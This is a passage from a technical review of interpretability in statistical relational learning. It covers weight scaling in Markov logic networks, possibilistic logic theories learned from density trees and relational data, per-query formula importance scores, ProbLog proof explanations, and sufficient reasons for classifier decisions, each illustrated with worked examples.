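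A single divisor also can't suit every atom in a formula. Weitkämper (2021; journal version 2025) proves this in *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* for formulas of the form P ⇒ R(x), such as "if there is an epidemic, x is sick". With an unscaled weight of 1, a person is sick during an epidemic with probability 0.731, whatever the population. But the probability of an epidemic tends to 0 as the population grows, because each healthy person makes an epidemic less likely. Dividing the weight by the population size n makes the probability of an epidemic tend to 0.378 instead. However, the probability that a person is sick during an epidemic then falls to 0.5025 in a population of 100, and it tends to 1/2 as n grows, whatever the original weight. The atom "there is an epidemic" occurs in n groundings, but each person's sickness occurs in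 only one, so the divisor that is right for the epidemic is far too large for the person.

Tousinejad and Koponen found a more general failure in models with one property and one relation. When all weights are divided by n, the number of individuals, the probability of every first-order statement tends to 0 or 1 as n grows. This behaviour is simpler than without scaling, but each statement's limit no longer depends on the model's formulas or weights. The theorem doesn't cover statements about proportions, so the weights could still affect what share of the population smokes.

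Koponen doubts that there is a single right way to scale. No known method always preserves the weights' influence, and in models with a single property, the weights keep their influence without scaling. She also asks why the limit of a rescaled model should count as the correct one. She suggests that a good rescaling should roughly preserve the original model's probabilities in large populations, but the methods above are designed to change them.

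### Directed models with known limits

Weitkämper's solution is to scale a directed model instead, relational logistic regression. The modeller orders the predicates so that each depends only on earlier ones, and the log-odds of an atom are a weighted sum of counts of the true groundings of certain formulas. Weitkämper divides each count by the number of possible groundings, which turns it into a proportion. Each dependency points to only one atom, so there is no conflict over which divisor to use.

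The weights are then easy to interpret. Suppose a student's success depends on the proportion of lessons that are good, with a weight of 3. If 60 percent of the lessons are good, they add 1.8 to the log-odds of success, whether there were ten lessons or a thousand. The weight is the difference in log-odds between a student whose lessons were all good and one whose lessons were all bad. Weitkämper proves that the probabilities in such a model converge as the number of individuals grows, and gives an algorithm that calculates the limits from the weights.

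The model is still not projective. In one of his examples, R(x) holds for each individual with probability 1/2, and the log-odds of Q(x) equal the proportion of individuals for which R holds. The probability that both R and Q hold for a given individual is 0.366 in a population of one and 0.338 in a population of two, and it tends to 0.311 as the population grows. But these differences are small, and the limit can be calculated.

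Whether a proportion is the right quantity depends on what is being modelled. Weitkämper notes that if success means being able to read and write, the number of good lessons may matter more than their proportion, since a student who attends enough of them will learn. In a model of a polluted lake, both the proportion of polluted tributaries and the number of people who pollute the lake directly might matter, and a modeller can scale the first weight and leave the second unscaled. Proportions also suit data from a random sample, because sampling roughly preserves proportions but not counts. To interpret a weight, a reader therefore has to know whether it applies to a count or a proportion.

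Directed models can't always replace Markov logic networks, because they don't allow circular dependencies. If Anna's smoking affects Bob's, and Bob's affects Anna's, the predicate Smokes depends on itself. Koponen proves that Markov logic networks whose formulas have no quantifiers differ from lifted Bayesian networks in what they can express. Lifted Bayesian networks are a broad class of directed models that includes several earlier kinds. One of her Markov logic networks has a single property and gives more weight to outcomes in which more pairs of individuals are alike. With only five individuals, the probability that all or none of them have the property is 0.978. A lifted Bayesian network with only that property has to treat the individuals as independent. If each has the property with probability 1/2, the probability that two given individuals both have it is 1/4, compared with nearly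 1/2 in the Markov logic network.

There are also distributions that only the directed models can express. In a lifted Bayesian network, each of n individuals can have a property independently with probability 1/√n, so the property becomes rarer as the population grows. Koponen proves that no Markov logic network without quantifiers matches this distribution in all large populations. Both results extend to any vocabulary with at least one predicate for a property.

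## Models built so that each formula can be read alone

In a Markov logic network, a formula's weight is added to whatever the other formulas contribute, so the formula does not fix a probability by itself. Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert avoid this addition by using possibilistic logic, a formalism from research on uncertain reasoning. In a possibilistic logic theory, each formula has a certainty between 0 and 1, and the most certain formula that a world violates determines the world's value:

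π(world) = 1 − the highest certainty among the formulas it violates

In possibilistic logic, a world that violates no formula has the value 1, and in most uses the values only rank the worlds. In *Interpretable Encoding of Densities using Possibilistic Logic*, Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert (2016) build theories whose values add up to 1 and are therefore probabilities. If a formula in such a theory has certainty c, every world that violates it has probability at most 1 − c. Other formulas can lower that probability further but can't raise it above 1 − c, so the bound holds in every such theory that contains the formula, and the formula can be read alone.

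### Birds, flight and Antarctica

The main example concerns whether a creature is a bird, whether it flies and whether it is Antarctic. The method starts with a density estimation tree learned from data. Like a decision tree, it consists of yes-or-no tests, but each endpoint gives the probability of every world that reaches it. The method then turns each endpoint into a formula that excludes exactly the worlds there. If each of those worlds has probability p, the formula's certainty is 1 − p.

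| Endpoint of the tree | Worlds | Probability of each | Formula | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not a bird, does not fly | 2 | 0.25 | it is a bird or it flies | 0.75 |
| not a bird, flies | 2 | 0.125 | things that fly are birds | 0.875 |
| bird, not Antarctic, flies | 1 | 0.1875 | birds that fly are Antarctic | 0.8125 |
| bird, Antarctic, does not fly | 1 | 0.0625 | Antarctic birds fly | 0.9375 |
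| bird, not Antarctic, does not fly | 1 | 0 | birds that are not Antarctic fly | 1 |
| bird, Antarctic, flies | 1 | 0 | Antarctic birds do not fly | 1 |

The first two endpoints cover two worlds each because the tree does not test whether a non-bird is Antarctic. The eight probabilities add up to 1. Each world violates exactly one formula, so the theory assigns it the same probability as the tree does.

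Some of these formulas look absurd, but logic can simplify them. A shorter formula can replace a longer one whenever it follows from formulas at least as certain as the longer one. "Antarctic birds fly" (0.9375) and "Antarctic birds do not fly" (1) can both hold only if there are no Antarctic birds, so "birds are not Antarctic" can replace the first. It then follows that all birds fly. Together with "birds that fly are Antarctic" (0.8125), this implies that there are no birds, so "it is not a bird" can replace that last formula.

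| Certainty | Simplified formula | Cap on each violating world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | birds that are not Antarctic fly | 0 |
| 1 | Antarctic birds do not fly | 0 |
| 0.9375 | birds are not Antarctic | 0.0625 |
| 0.875 | things that fly are birds | 0.125 |
| 0.8125 | it is not a bird | 0.1875 |
| 0.75 | it is a bird or it flies | 0.25 |

Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert (2016), in *Stratified Knowledge Bases as Interpretable Probabilistic Models (Extended Abstract)*, print this simplified list without its last formula. The omission doesn't affect the ranking of worlds, because the last formula contradicts the two above it, but it does affect the probabilities. Without it, the two worlds with a flightless non-bird violate no formula and get the value 1 each, and the eight values add up to 2.5. Kuželka and colleagues note that calculating probabilities requires the lowest level, although a formula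 that is always false can replace the one omitted there.

### What the certainties leave open

"Birds are not Antarctic" has certainty 0.9375, but only 75 percent of birds live outside Antarctica (0.1875 out of 0.25). The certainty limits the probability of a world with an Antarctic bird as a share of all worlds, not of the worlds with birds, so a reader may wrongly conclude that about 94 percent of birds live elsewhere. "Things that fly are birds" is even more misleading, because its certainty is 0.875 but only 43 percent of flying things are birds (0.1875 out of 0.4375).

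The caps also become less informative as the number of properties grows. With 16 properties there are 65,536 worlds, and a formula such as "if A then B" is violated in a quarter of them. If its certainty is 0.9999, each of these 16,384 worlds can have a probability of up to 0.0001. These caps add up to more than 1, so the certainty does not even guarantee that the formula is more likely true than false. A reader can still interpret the formula correctly on its own, but learns very little from it. The order of the certainties is more useful, but using it requires comparing formulas with one another.

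### Finding the most probable worlds

Most probable world inference needs only this order. The software adds the evidence with certainty 1 and finds the lowest threshold at which the evidence is consistent with all the formulas at or above it. It discards the formulas below the threshold and draws ordinary logical conclusions from the rest. A satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, performs each consistency check. Each check halves the range of possible thresholds, so a theory with 100 different certainties requires only about seven checks.

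Suppose we know only that a creature is a bird. This contradicts "it is not a bird", so the software discards that formula and the one below it. The remaining formulas imply that the bird is not Antarctic and flies. If we then learn that the bird is Antarctic, this also contradicts "birds are not Antarctic", so only the two formulas with certainty 1 remain. They imply that the bird does not fly. The theory can therefore express a rule with exceptions by giving the exceptions a higher certainty than the rule.

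The most probable world can still be a poor guide to a single property. If we know only that something flies, the software concludes that it is a bird, although the probability is just 0.43. The most probable world is the one where it is a non-Antarctic bird, at 0.1875, but the two non-bird worlds have 0.125 each and are more probable together. The same can happen in Markov logic when inference uses the most probable world. Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert (2015) explain in *Encoding Markov Logic Networks in Possibilistic Logic* that a possibilistic theory can capture every conclusion with probability above one half only if the distribution is "big-stepped", which roughly means that each world is more probable than all the less probable worlds together.

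The software computes a probability by counting worlds instead of only checking consistency. Four worlds contain something that flies. One has probability 0.1875, two have 0.125 each and one has 0, so the probability that something flies is their sum, 0.4375. In larger theories, a program called a model counter finds how many worlds belong to each level, and the software multiplies each count by the probability of a single world at that level.

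Discarding whole levels can also remove formulas that have nothing to do with the conflict, a side effect known as drowning. In an example from Kuželka and colleagues, gardeners do not have hay fever (certainty 0.9) and people who cough do (0.8). For a gardener who coughs, the software discards the second formula and concludes that the person has no hay fever. If the theory also contained a formula about traffic with certainty 0.7, the software would discard that too.

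### Editing by experts

Kuželka and colleagues argue that experts can correct such a theory by editing its formulas directly. In their bird example, an expert deletes "Antarctic birds do not fly" because albatrosses live in Antarctica and can fly. This has the desired effect in the simplified list. The software now responds to a query about an Antarctic bird by discarding "birds are not Antarctic" and everything below it, and it draws no conclusion about whether the bird flies.

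However, "birds are not Antarctic" depended on the deleted formula. Kuželka and colleagues mention that an edit requires some bookkeeping to check whether earlier simplifications still hold. Here, undoing the simplifications would bring back "Antarctic birds fly" and "birds that fly are Antarctic". The deleted formula was the only one in the original list that limited the probability of a flying Antarctic bird, so without it that would become the most probable creature. An expert can understand a formula alone and still need to know where the other formulas came from before deleting it.

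An expert can also change the order. If the expert says that Antarctic birds are more common than flying creatures that are not birds, Kuželka and colleagues make "things that fly are birds" more certain than "birds are not Antarctic". Swapping the two is enough if only the ranking matters. To keep the values usable as probabilities, they also have to refit the certainties to the data while preserving the expert's order. They do this with geometric programming, a kind of optimisation that standard software can handle.

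If the data match the original tree, refitting raises the probability of the world with a flightless Antarctic bird from 0.0625 to about 0.104 and lowers the probability of each of the two worlds with a flying non-bird from 0.125 to about the same value. Flying non-birds therefore still have a total probability of about 0.208, twice that of Antarctic birds. The expert's statement compares groups of worlds, but the order the expert entered compares single worlds, so the theory satisfies the order and still violates the statement.

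### Size and accuracy on flat tables

Simplification can save a lot of space. If a distribution is uniform over the worlds that satisfy "a₁ or a₂", "a₃ or a₄" and so on, its density tree grows exponentially with the number of pairs, but the theory needs only one short formula for each pair. Kuželka and colleagues also approximate theories with smaller ones by merging the most certain levels, which affects only the order of the least probable worlds.

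They tested the method on three datasets with yes-or-no variables: NLTCS (16 variables), MSNBC (17) and Plants (69), which records the US states and Canadian provinces where plants grow. They compared the theories with Markov networks learned from the same data.

| Data | Formulas in theory | Average length | Average branch of the tree | Terms in Markov network | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
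| NLTCS | 121 | 3.0 | 10.9 | 135 | 1.9 |
| MSNBC | 258 | 4.5 | 10.8 | 136 | 1.9 |
| Plants | 632 | 7.15 | 18.6 | 2,322 | 2.0 |

The formulas are much shorter than the branches they came from, but there are almost as many formulas as branches. On NLTCS and MSNBC, the theory is also longer in total than the Markov network. The theory may still be easier to understand, because a reader does not have to add up its numbers. However, nobody could take in 632 formulas at once.

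Kuželka and colleagues gave the models the values of some variables in each test case and had them predict the rest. The possibilistic theories were generally more accurate when few variables were known, and the Markov networks were slightly more accurate when many were known. The Markov networks used approximate inference, which may account for part of the difference. The Markov networks also assigned a higher likelihood to the test data on all three datasets. Cutting the possibilistic theories to a tenth of their size usually made little difference to the predictions. On NLTCS, however, the reduced theory consisted of 16 single-literal formulas and did no better than predicting "false" for every variable.

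They also give a small example in which, according to the theory, people who default on their credit are typically married men with a university education. The ranking does not show how narrow the margin is. In a Markov network that Kuželka and colleagues learned from the same data, the printed weights make a single man with a university education about 1.1 times as probable as a married one.

### Translating a Markov logic network

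Users can also keep a Markov logic network for predictions and use possibilistic logic only to read it. In 2015, Kuželka and colleagues showed that, for a fixed list of individuals, every Markov logic network has a possibilistic theory that ranks the possible worlds in the same order. The two therefore give the same answers in most probable world inference.

Translating a Markov logic network into possibilistic logic is difficult because penalties add up in Markov logic but not in possibilistic logic. In one of the paper's examples, smokers tend to have cancer. A Markov logic network penalises a world with two healthy smokers twice as much as a world with one. A possibilistic theory with only the formula "smokers have cancer" gives both worlds the same value. To separate them, it also needs the formula "if two people smoke, at least one of them has cancer", with a higher certainty. In general,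 the translation may need a formula for every combination of the network's groundings. Twenty groundings have 1,048,575 non-empty combinations, and even the smoking formula for five people has 25 groundings.

Kuželka and colleagues therefore also construct shorter theories that are guaranteed to be correct only when the evidence contains at most a chosen number of facts. For a 15-formula network that predicts the subjects of computer science papers, the translation had 200 formulas when the evidence was limited to at most two facts. But one of them was the mistaken rule that anyone who wrote a paper outside AI wrote no other paper, a mistake that is hard to see in the original network.

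This strange rule follows from two assumptions in the network: that a paper is about AI unless there is evidence to the contrary, and that papers by the same author share a subject. If one paper is known not to be about AI, both assumptions can still hold if the network infers that its author did not write the other paper. Kuželka and colleagues note that this does no harm when the authors are known and the network only predicts subjects, but that it makes the network unsuitable for predicting authorship.

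### Learning from relational data

In 2017, Kuželka and colleagues extended the approach to relations. A relational database describes one large world, and one example is not enough to estimate a distribution over worlds. Their method works around this problem in four steps.

The software repeatedly picks k individuals at random, keeps only the facts that involve nobody else, and replaces the names with numbers. The resulting distribution over small worlds is called a relational marginal distribution. Suppose Alice and Bob are friends, Bob and Eve are friends, and only Alice smokes. With k = 2, there are three pairs. The formula "friends of smokers smoke" is false for Alice and Bob and true for the other two pairs, so its probability is 2/3.

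**Finding hard rules.** The software generates every formula up to a certain length and keeps those without a counterexample in the data. These rules get certainty 1. The next step needs examples of false atoms, and the hard rules help select them. Most pairs of people in a department are not adviser and student, but many of these pairs are uninformative because a hard rule already excludes them. The software keeps only false atoms that the hard rules allow.

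**Finding uncertain rules.** For each predicate, the software searches for Horn rules, each of which has one atom as its conclusion and a list of atoms as its conditions. It starts with no conditions, adds one condition at a time, and keeps a fixed number of the most accurate candidates at each stage.

The software starts with the hard rules and tries each candidate at every position in the order of certainty. It keeps a candidate if adding it makes the sampled fragments more probable, and removes any rule that follows from more certain ones. For a given order, it finds the best certainties by geometric programming.

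The learned rules are easy to translate into English. One rule from a dataset about yeast proteins is that if two proteins belong to the same complex and one is found at a certain location, the other is found there too. A rule from the university department dataset is that people who advise students are faculty members. A more suspicious rule from the same dataset is that anyone who has written a paper with a student who has not yet taken the qualifying exams is an adjunct. Someone from the department could question this rule without looking at the others.

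The certainties describe fragments with k individuals, so they do not cap the probability of a world that contains a whole department. When the software makes predictions for a larger group, it applies the rules to everyone and uses only the order of the rules' certainties. In Markov logic, probabilities drift as the group grows. This method avoids that problem by giving no probabilities for the larger group.

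### Comparison with Markov logic networks

Kuželka and colleagues compared the method with Markov logic networks learned by Alchemy's default structure learner. For the university data, they trained on three research areas and tested on the other two. For the yeast data, they split the proteins and other individuals in half so that none appeared in both training and testing. They gave each model a growing number of facts from the test data and counted the atoms with the wrong truth value in its most probable world.

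| | University department (UW-CSE) | Yeast proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilistic theory | 18 uncertain rules, 116 hard rules | 5 uncertain rules, 112 hard rules |
| Markov logic network | 24 formulas | base rates and one symmetry rule |
| Possibilistic theory more accurate with | up to about 250 known facts | up to about 1,500 known facts |

On the university data, inference was also 10 to 100 times faster than in the Markov logic network. The possibilistic software needs a few satisfiability checks, while the Markov logic software has to find the best trade-off among all the weights.

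These results are weaker evidence for the method than they first appear. The Markov logic network for the yeast data had learned only that interactions between proteins are mutual, so it could predict almost nothing. The structure learner dates from 2005, and Kok and Domingos had already improved on it with LHL in 2009. The possibilistic theories are also longer than they look, because the paper prints only the uncertain rules. With the hard rules included, the university theory has 134 formulas, compared with 24 in the Markov logic network. Some hard rules may be coincidences, since a rule counts as hard if the training data contain no exception to it. Kuželka and colleagues call their models "considerably more interpretable", but they did not test this on other readers.

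### One exception and many weak reasons

With more evidence than the table shows, the Markov logic networks made fewer errors. Kuželka and colleagues attribute this to the networks' ability to combine many weak or conflicting pieces of evidence. Suppose Bob has ten friends, nine of whom smoke, and that the only uncertain formula is the smoking formula. In a Markov logic network with a weight of 1.2, the nine smokers and the one non-smoker give log-odds of 9.6, so Bob almost certainly smokes. The formula fails for the non-smoking friend if Bob smokes, and for Bob if he does not. In a possibilistic theory, nine violations count no more than one, so the software discards the formula and draws no conclusion.

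A single exception can also affect conclusions about people it does not involve. If Anna smokes and her friend Bob does not, the evidence contradicts the smoking formula, and the software discards the formula for everyone. The software can then no longer infer that Dana smokes from the fact that her friend Chris does. Paskin's proposal, which Richardson and Domingos contrasted with Markov logic, had the same weakness.

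Large evidence sets can also lead to too many conclusions, as happened with the yeast data. Kuželka, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Reasoning in Relational Domains*, explain how a nearly perfect rule can cause this. If a million individuals form a chain and only the first has a rare property, the rule that each individual passes the property on to the next fails for only one pair out of about 500 billion. But if the evidence contains the chain and the first individual's property, applying the rule wrongly gives the property to the other 999,999. Most probable world inference in a Markov logic network with the same rule can make the same mistake.

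Their first remedy is to accept a conclusion only if it follows from evidence about at most k individuals. In the chain, this limits the number of errors to k − 1. They also prove a general bound on the errors, but it weakens as the population grows. For example, if the rules hold in 99.9 percent of pairs, k = 2, and there are more than 500 people, the bound on wrong conclusions about a property such as smoking exceeds the number of people.

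The second remedy is voting, which requires several groups of k individuals to support the same conclusion. If the number of pairs supporting each conclusion about a person must equal a tenth of the population, the same rules give wrong conclusions about at most 2 percent of people, whatever the population's size. But this is a very high threshold. Among 1,000 people, Bob would need 100 friends who smoke before the software concluded that he smokes.

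### Other work on possibilistic learning

Several papers have developed the theory further. *Relational Marginal Problems* (2017) studies when statistics about small fragments are compatible with domains of different sizes. It proves that statistics possible for one domain size remain possible for others if they are far enough from the limits of what is possible. *On the Learnability of Possibilistic Theories* (2020) shows that several algorithms for exactly learning fragments of first-order logic can be adapted to possibilistic versions of those fragments.

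*Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns if-then rules with certainties from complete examples of what should be true. In its medical example, the program already contains the rule that a vomiting patient who has not taken medicine A gets medicine B. From two correct outcomes and one incorrect one, the algorithm finds the missing rule that a patient who has not taken B gets A. The certainties express priority rather than probability, so unlike those in the bird example, they do not cap the probability of a world. Hu and colleagues proved the algorithm correct for rules with certainties but implemented it only for ordinary rules, because they knew of no efficient solver for the full language.

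## Explaining a single prediction from a logical model

Someone can understand every formula in a model and still not know why it gives Bob an 80 percent chance of smoking, because the prediction also depends on facts about Bob and the people around him. *Fine-Grained Explanations using Markov Logic* (Al Farabi, Sarkhel and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a spam filter that has one weighted formula for each word. Listing the formulas with the largest weights would give the same explanation for every email, including emails that contain none of the words in those formulas.

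In possibilistic logic, the software derives each conclusion by an ordinary proof from the formulas it has kept, and it can show that proof. This is one reason Kuželka and colleagues translate Markov logic networks into possibilistic theories. In a Markov logic network, many formulas may contribute to a prediction at once, so an explanation has to include how much each one matters.

### Scoring formulas for one query

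Al Farabi and colleagues give each formula a score for one query atom, the ground atom whose probability the user wants explained. In a possible world that agrees with the evidence, the software counts the formula's true groundings twice, once with the query atom true and once with it false, and multiplies the difference by the formula's weight. It averages the results over many worlds drawn by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks an atom outside the evidence and redraws its value given the current values of all the others.

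Their example has a query predicate R and two other predicates, S1 and S2. For an individual with S1 true and S2 false, the scores are as follows.

| Formula | Weight | True groundings if R is true | True groundings if R is false | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and S1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R and S2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S1 and S2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores add up to 0.5, which is the log-odds of R, so R has a probability of 0.622. The formula with the largest weight contributes nothing, because it doesn't mention R. The same weights give a different explanation for another individual, with S1 and S2 both false, because all three scores are then 0 and the probability of R is 0.5.

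A formula's score combines the effects of all its groundings. In the earlier example, where six of Bob's ten friends smoke, the smoking formula's score of 2.4 for Bob covers all ten friends. A user would need a separate score for each friend to see which ones matter.

### Why the scores may not add up

The scores are harder to interpret when some of the other atoms are unknown. Suppose S1 is true but S2 is unknown. Adding the third formula, "S1 and S2", makes S2 more likely, and because S2 supports R, the probability of R rises from 0.699 to 0.719. The third formula's own score is still 0, since changing R never changes whether that formula is true. Its effect is included in the score of "R and S2", which rises from 0.36 to 0.45. A user who looked only at the scores would not learn that the third formula had any effect.

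Al Farabi and colleagues state a theorem that the sum of the scores becomes proportional to the log-odds of the query atom as the number of samples grows, and they end their proof by stating that the two are equal. This is not true in general. Each sampled world provides the log-odds of the query atom given everything else in that world, and the average of these conditional log-odds can differ from the atom's overall log-odds. The first step of the proof is wrong because it replaces the logarithm of a ratio of two sums with a sum of logarithms.

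The difference can be large enough to reverse the explanation. An example is a model with no evidence and two formulas, "R" with weight 1 and "R and S" with weight −10.

| R | S | Score of the world | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | e^−9 ≈ 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| true | false | e^1 ≈ 2.718 | 0.576 |
| false | true | 1 | 0.212 |
| false | false | 1 | 0.212 |

R has a probability of 0.576, so its log-odds are 0.31. The first formula's importance score is 1, and the second's is −10 times the probability of S, or −2.12. The scores add up to −1.12, which corresponds to a probability of 0.25, so they wrongly make R look more likely to be false than true. The second score is an average that includes a penalty of 10 for making R true in worlds where S is true. But this penalty rarely applies, because S is almost always false when R is true.

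Al Farabi and colleagues also point out that no sampling is needed when every atom except the query atoms is known and each grounding contains exactly one query atom. Every sampled world then gives the same scores, which add up exactly to the log-odds. This is why the calculation for Bob and his ten friends is exact, as long as we know which friends smoke. In other cases the scores may still be a useful guide to which formulas matter, but users should not add them up to get a probability.

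### The Yelp study

Al Farabi and colleagues tested their explanations on about 60 students from a machine learning course at the University of Memphis or a machine learning club. One group rated explanations based on the scores, and the other rated explanations from LIME, a widely used method that explains a classifier's prediction by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour on similar inputs. The students did not know which method they were rating.

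The explanations concerned restaurant reviews from Yelp, and there were two tasks:

- **Spam.** The Markov logic network predicted whether Yelp had filtered out a review as spam. It used the words of the review and relations between reviews, such as the rule that if one review by a person is spam, another by the same person probably is too. Students saw the five formulas with the highest scores, translated into English. LIME's explanations listed only words and phrases.
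- **Sentiment.** The researchers hid some words of each review, and the network inferred the hidden words together with whether the review was positive. It could use other reviews by the same person. Both methods explained the prediction with a list of weighted words, but the network's list could include hidden words.

The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7 on spam, and its accuracy on sentiment was about 0.9. Students rated individual explanations from 1 to 5. They also rated whether the explanations had helped them understand and trust the classifier more, and whether they could now classify new reviews themselves. The Markov logic explanations had higher average ratings on both tasks.

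The only significance test concerned a different question, whether students wanted more explanation, less or the same amount. The researchers coded these answers as 1, 2 and 3, with "the right amount" as the best. The average was 2.22 for their method and 1.63 for LIME (p = 0.03). These averages depend on the assumption that wanting more explanation is worse than wanting less.

The study shows that these students preferred the Markov logic explanations, but not that they understood the predictions better. Students reported whether they could classify new reviews, but nobody tested them. The comparison also varied both the model and the explanation method. On the spam task, LIME explained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that used only the text, so its explanations could not include relations between reviews. Students may have preferred the richer model rather than the method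 of explaining it. They also all knew some machine learning, so the result may not apply to ordinary Yelp users.

### Formulas that make a conclusion more probable

Software can also look for a few formulas that together support the conclusion, instead of scoring every formula. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) defines an explanation as a set of formulas from the model that, if assumed true, makes the conclusion more probable. In the paper's example, the statement a has a weight of 1 and the rule "if a then b" has a weight of 2, which gives b a probability of 0.73. Assuming a raises this to 0.88, assuming the rule raises it to 0.79, and assuming both makes b certain.

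Assuming both are true has the largest effect, but the probability that they are is only 0.53. The same problem arises whenever an explanation logically implies its conclusion, because assuming the explanation raises the conclusion's probability to 1, however doubtful the explanation is. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore rank explanations by a combination of how much they raise the conclusion's probability and how probable they are themselves. The user chooses how much each counts.

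The method can also take into account what the reader already believes, which Belle treats as a more demanding kind of explanation. Suppose the software explains b with a and "if a then b", but the reader is fairly sure that c is true and that a and c can't both be true. Given those beliefs, the explanation has a probability of only about 0.1. If the software adds that a and c can both be true, and the reader accepts that they are, the probability rises to 0.5. The method needs a model of the reader's beliefs, which is at best an approximation. It also uses propositional logic, so it does not cover statements about individuals in general.

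### Proofs as explanations

*On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) defines an explanation as a minimal set of probabilistic facts from which the conclusion follows under the program's rules. There, an explanation's probability is the product of its facts' probabilities. The earlier program with probabilities 0.38 for stress and 0.509 for influence has two explanations of why Bob smokes. The table gives the probability of each before and after we learn that Anna smokes.

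| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is under stress | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Anna is under stress and influences Bob | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| At least one of these | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The probabilities of the explanations add up to more than the probability that Bob smokes, because both explanations can hold at once. The table also shows that learning that Anna smokes makes it more likely that Bob is under stress, since he may have influenced her. But Anna doesn't appear in the proof "Bob is under stress, so he smokes", so the proof can't show why evidence about her changed its probability.

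*Explaining Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Vidal, 2024) argues that another common kind of explanation, the total choice, is less helpful. A total choice specifies whether each probabilistic fact holds, including many facts that are irrelevant to the conclusion. If Bob smokes because of stress, for example, a total choice must still specify whether he influences Anna. In this program, ten of the sixteen total choices make Bob smoke, although there are only two minimal explanations. A total choice also doesn't show the steps that lead to the conclusion.

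The most probable total choice can suggest a different reason from the most probable proof. Suppose Bob is under stress with probability 0.4, Anna is under stress with probability 0.6, and she influences him with probability 0.6. The most probable proof that Bob smokes is that he is under stress, which has probability 0.4, compared with 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the proof through Anna's influence. But in the most probable total choice that makes him smoke, he is not under stress and smokes because of Anna. Leaving aside his influence on her, this choice has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, while the most probable choice in which he is under stress has probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144.

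Vidal's solution is to show the proofs as trees, with the most probable first. In one example, a person has covid with probability 0.9 if a PCR test is positive. People can also catch it from an infected contact, but only if they are not protected. Two people have been in contact, and both have tested positive. The software would explain the first person's infection in two ways:

- The person tested positive (probability 0.9).
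- The person had contact with someone who has covid, as that person's own positive test indicates, and was not protected (probability 0.147).

Together they give a probability of 0.915. The second proof is harder to present because it contains a negation. To show that someone was not protected, the software has to rule out every way of being protected. An earlier technique would create twelve branches for this condition, or 144 if it applied to two people, and most of the branches would differ only in the choices they record. Vidal combines the choices into one logical expression: the person wore no FFP2 mask and was either unvaccinated, or vulnerable and not young. With a short template for each predicate, software could turn the tree into English sentences.

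Vidal had not yet built such a tool or tested the explanations on users. The method also does not handle evidence, so it could produce the "before" column for Bob but not the "after" column, although users often want to know how a particular piece of evidence affected a prediction.

Another difficulty is that a conclusion generally has exponentially many proofs, according to *Infinite probability computation by cyclic explanation graphs* (2013). A derivation with 20 steps and two ways to complete each step has 1,048,576 proofs. Software can store them compactly by recording the alternatives for each step only once, but a person can't read them all. Showing only the best proof may leave out most of the explanation. Suppose Bob is not under stress and has 20 friends who certainly smoke, each of whom influences him with probability 0.1. He smokes with probability 0.88, but each proof has a probability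 of only 0.1.

Proofs also look like causal explanations, but a program learned from data may have its rules the wrong way round. Suppose half of the people in a dataset are under stress, 60 percent of those people smoke, and nobody else does. In one program, stress makes people smoke with probability 0.6. In another, 30 percent of people smoke, smoking always causes stress, and other causes produce stress with probability 2/7. Both programs fit the data equally well, but smoking is proved from stress in the first and stress from smoking in the second. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) studies when a learned program can answer questions about interventions. It builds on the fact that, under suitable assumptions, the pattern of dependencies and independencies in the data is often enough to identify the causal structure. When the data cover only stress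 and smoking, the dependence between them doesn't show which causes the other.

### Facts that force a decision

*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) describes how to use logic to explain classifiers that, unlike the models above, may not consist of formulas. If a classifier has discrete inputs and outputs, its behaviour is a logical function, even if it computes its answers with probabilities or a neural network. Software can compile this function into a circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" operations that gives the same answer as the classifier for every input. It can then search the circuit for sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and from which no fact can be dropped without losing the guarantee.

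*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) works through a classifier for university admissions. The classifier's inputs are whether an applicant has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam, and has a good enough grade average. It admits an applicant if the calculated probability of admission is at least 0.5. Four of the sixteen possible applicants are shown below.

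| Applicant has | Probability | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 0.997 | admit | experience and grades; experience, first application and exam; first application, exam and grades |
| experience and grades only | 0.906 | admit | experience and grades |
| all except grades | 0.564 | admit | experience, first application and exam |
| experience and first application only | 0.255 | reject | failed exam and low grades |

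The applicant in the first row would still be admitted if they had failed the exam and applied before, because experience and grades are enough. Reversing the decision would take at least two changes, such as removing the experience and lowering the grades. Unlike an explanation from LIME, which approximates the classifier, a sufficient reason is guaranteed to be correct for the classifier it describes. But it explains only the decision, so although the applicants with probabilities of 0.564 and 0.997 are both admitted, their sufficient reasons do not show how close the applicant at 0.564 was to rejection.

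Sufficient reasons can also reveal bias. Darwiche calls a decision biased if changing only protected features, which should not affect the outcome, would reverse it. Suppose the university must not consider whether someone has applied before. The decision about the applicant with everything except good grades is biased, because its only sufficient reason includes the first application. If the same person had applied before, the probability would fall to 0.122 and the classifier would reject them. The decision about the applicant with all four features is not biased, because experience and grades guarantee it. But its other two sufficient reasons include the first application, which proves that the classifier makes a biased decision about at least one possible applicant.

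### Many reasons and strange reasons

A single decision can have many sufficient reasons. Suppose a Markov logic network contains only the smoking formula, and Bob has ten friends. Bob is more likely than not to smoke if at least six of them smoke. If eight of them do, any six of those eight are a sufficient reason, so there are 28 sufficient reasons. The statement "at least six of his ten friends smoke" is much easier to understand than a list of all 28.

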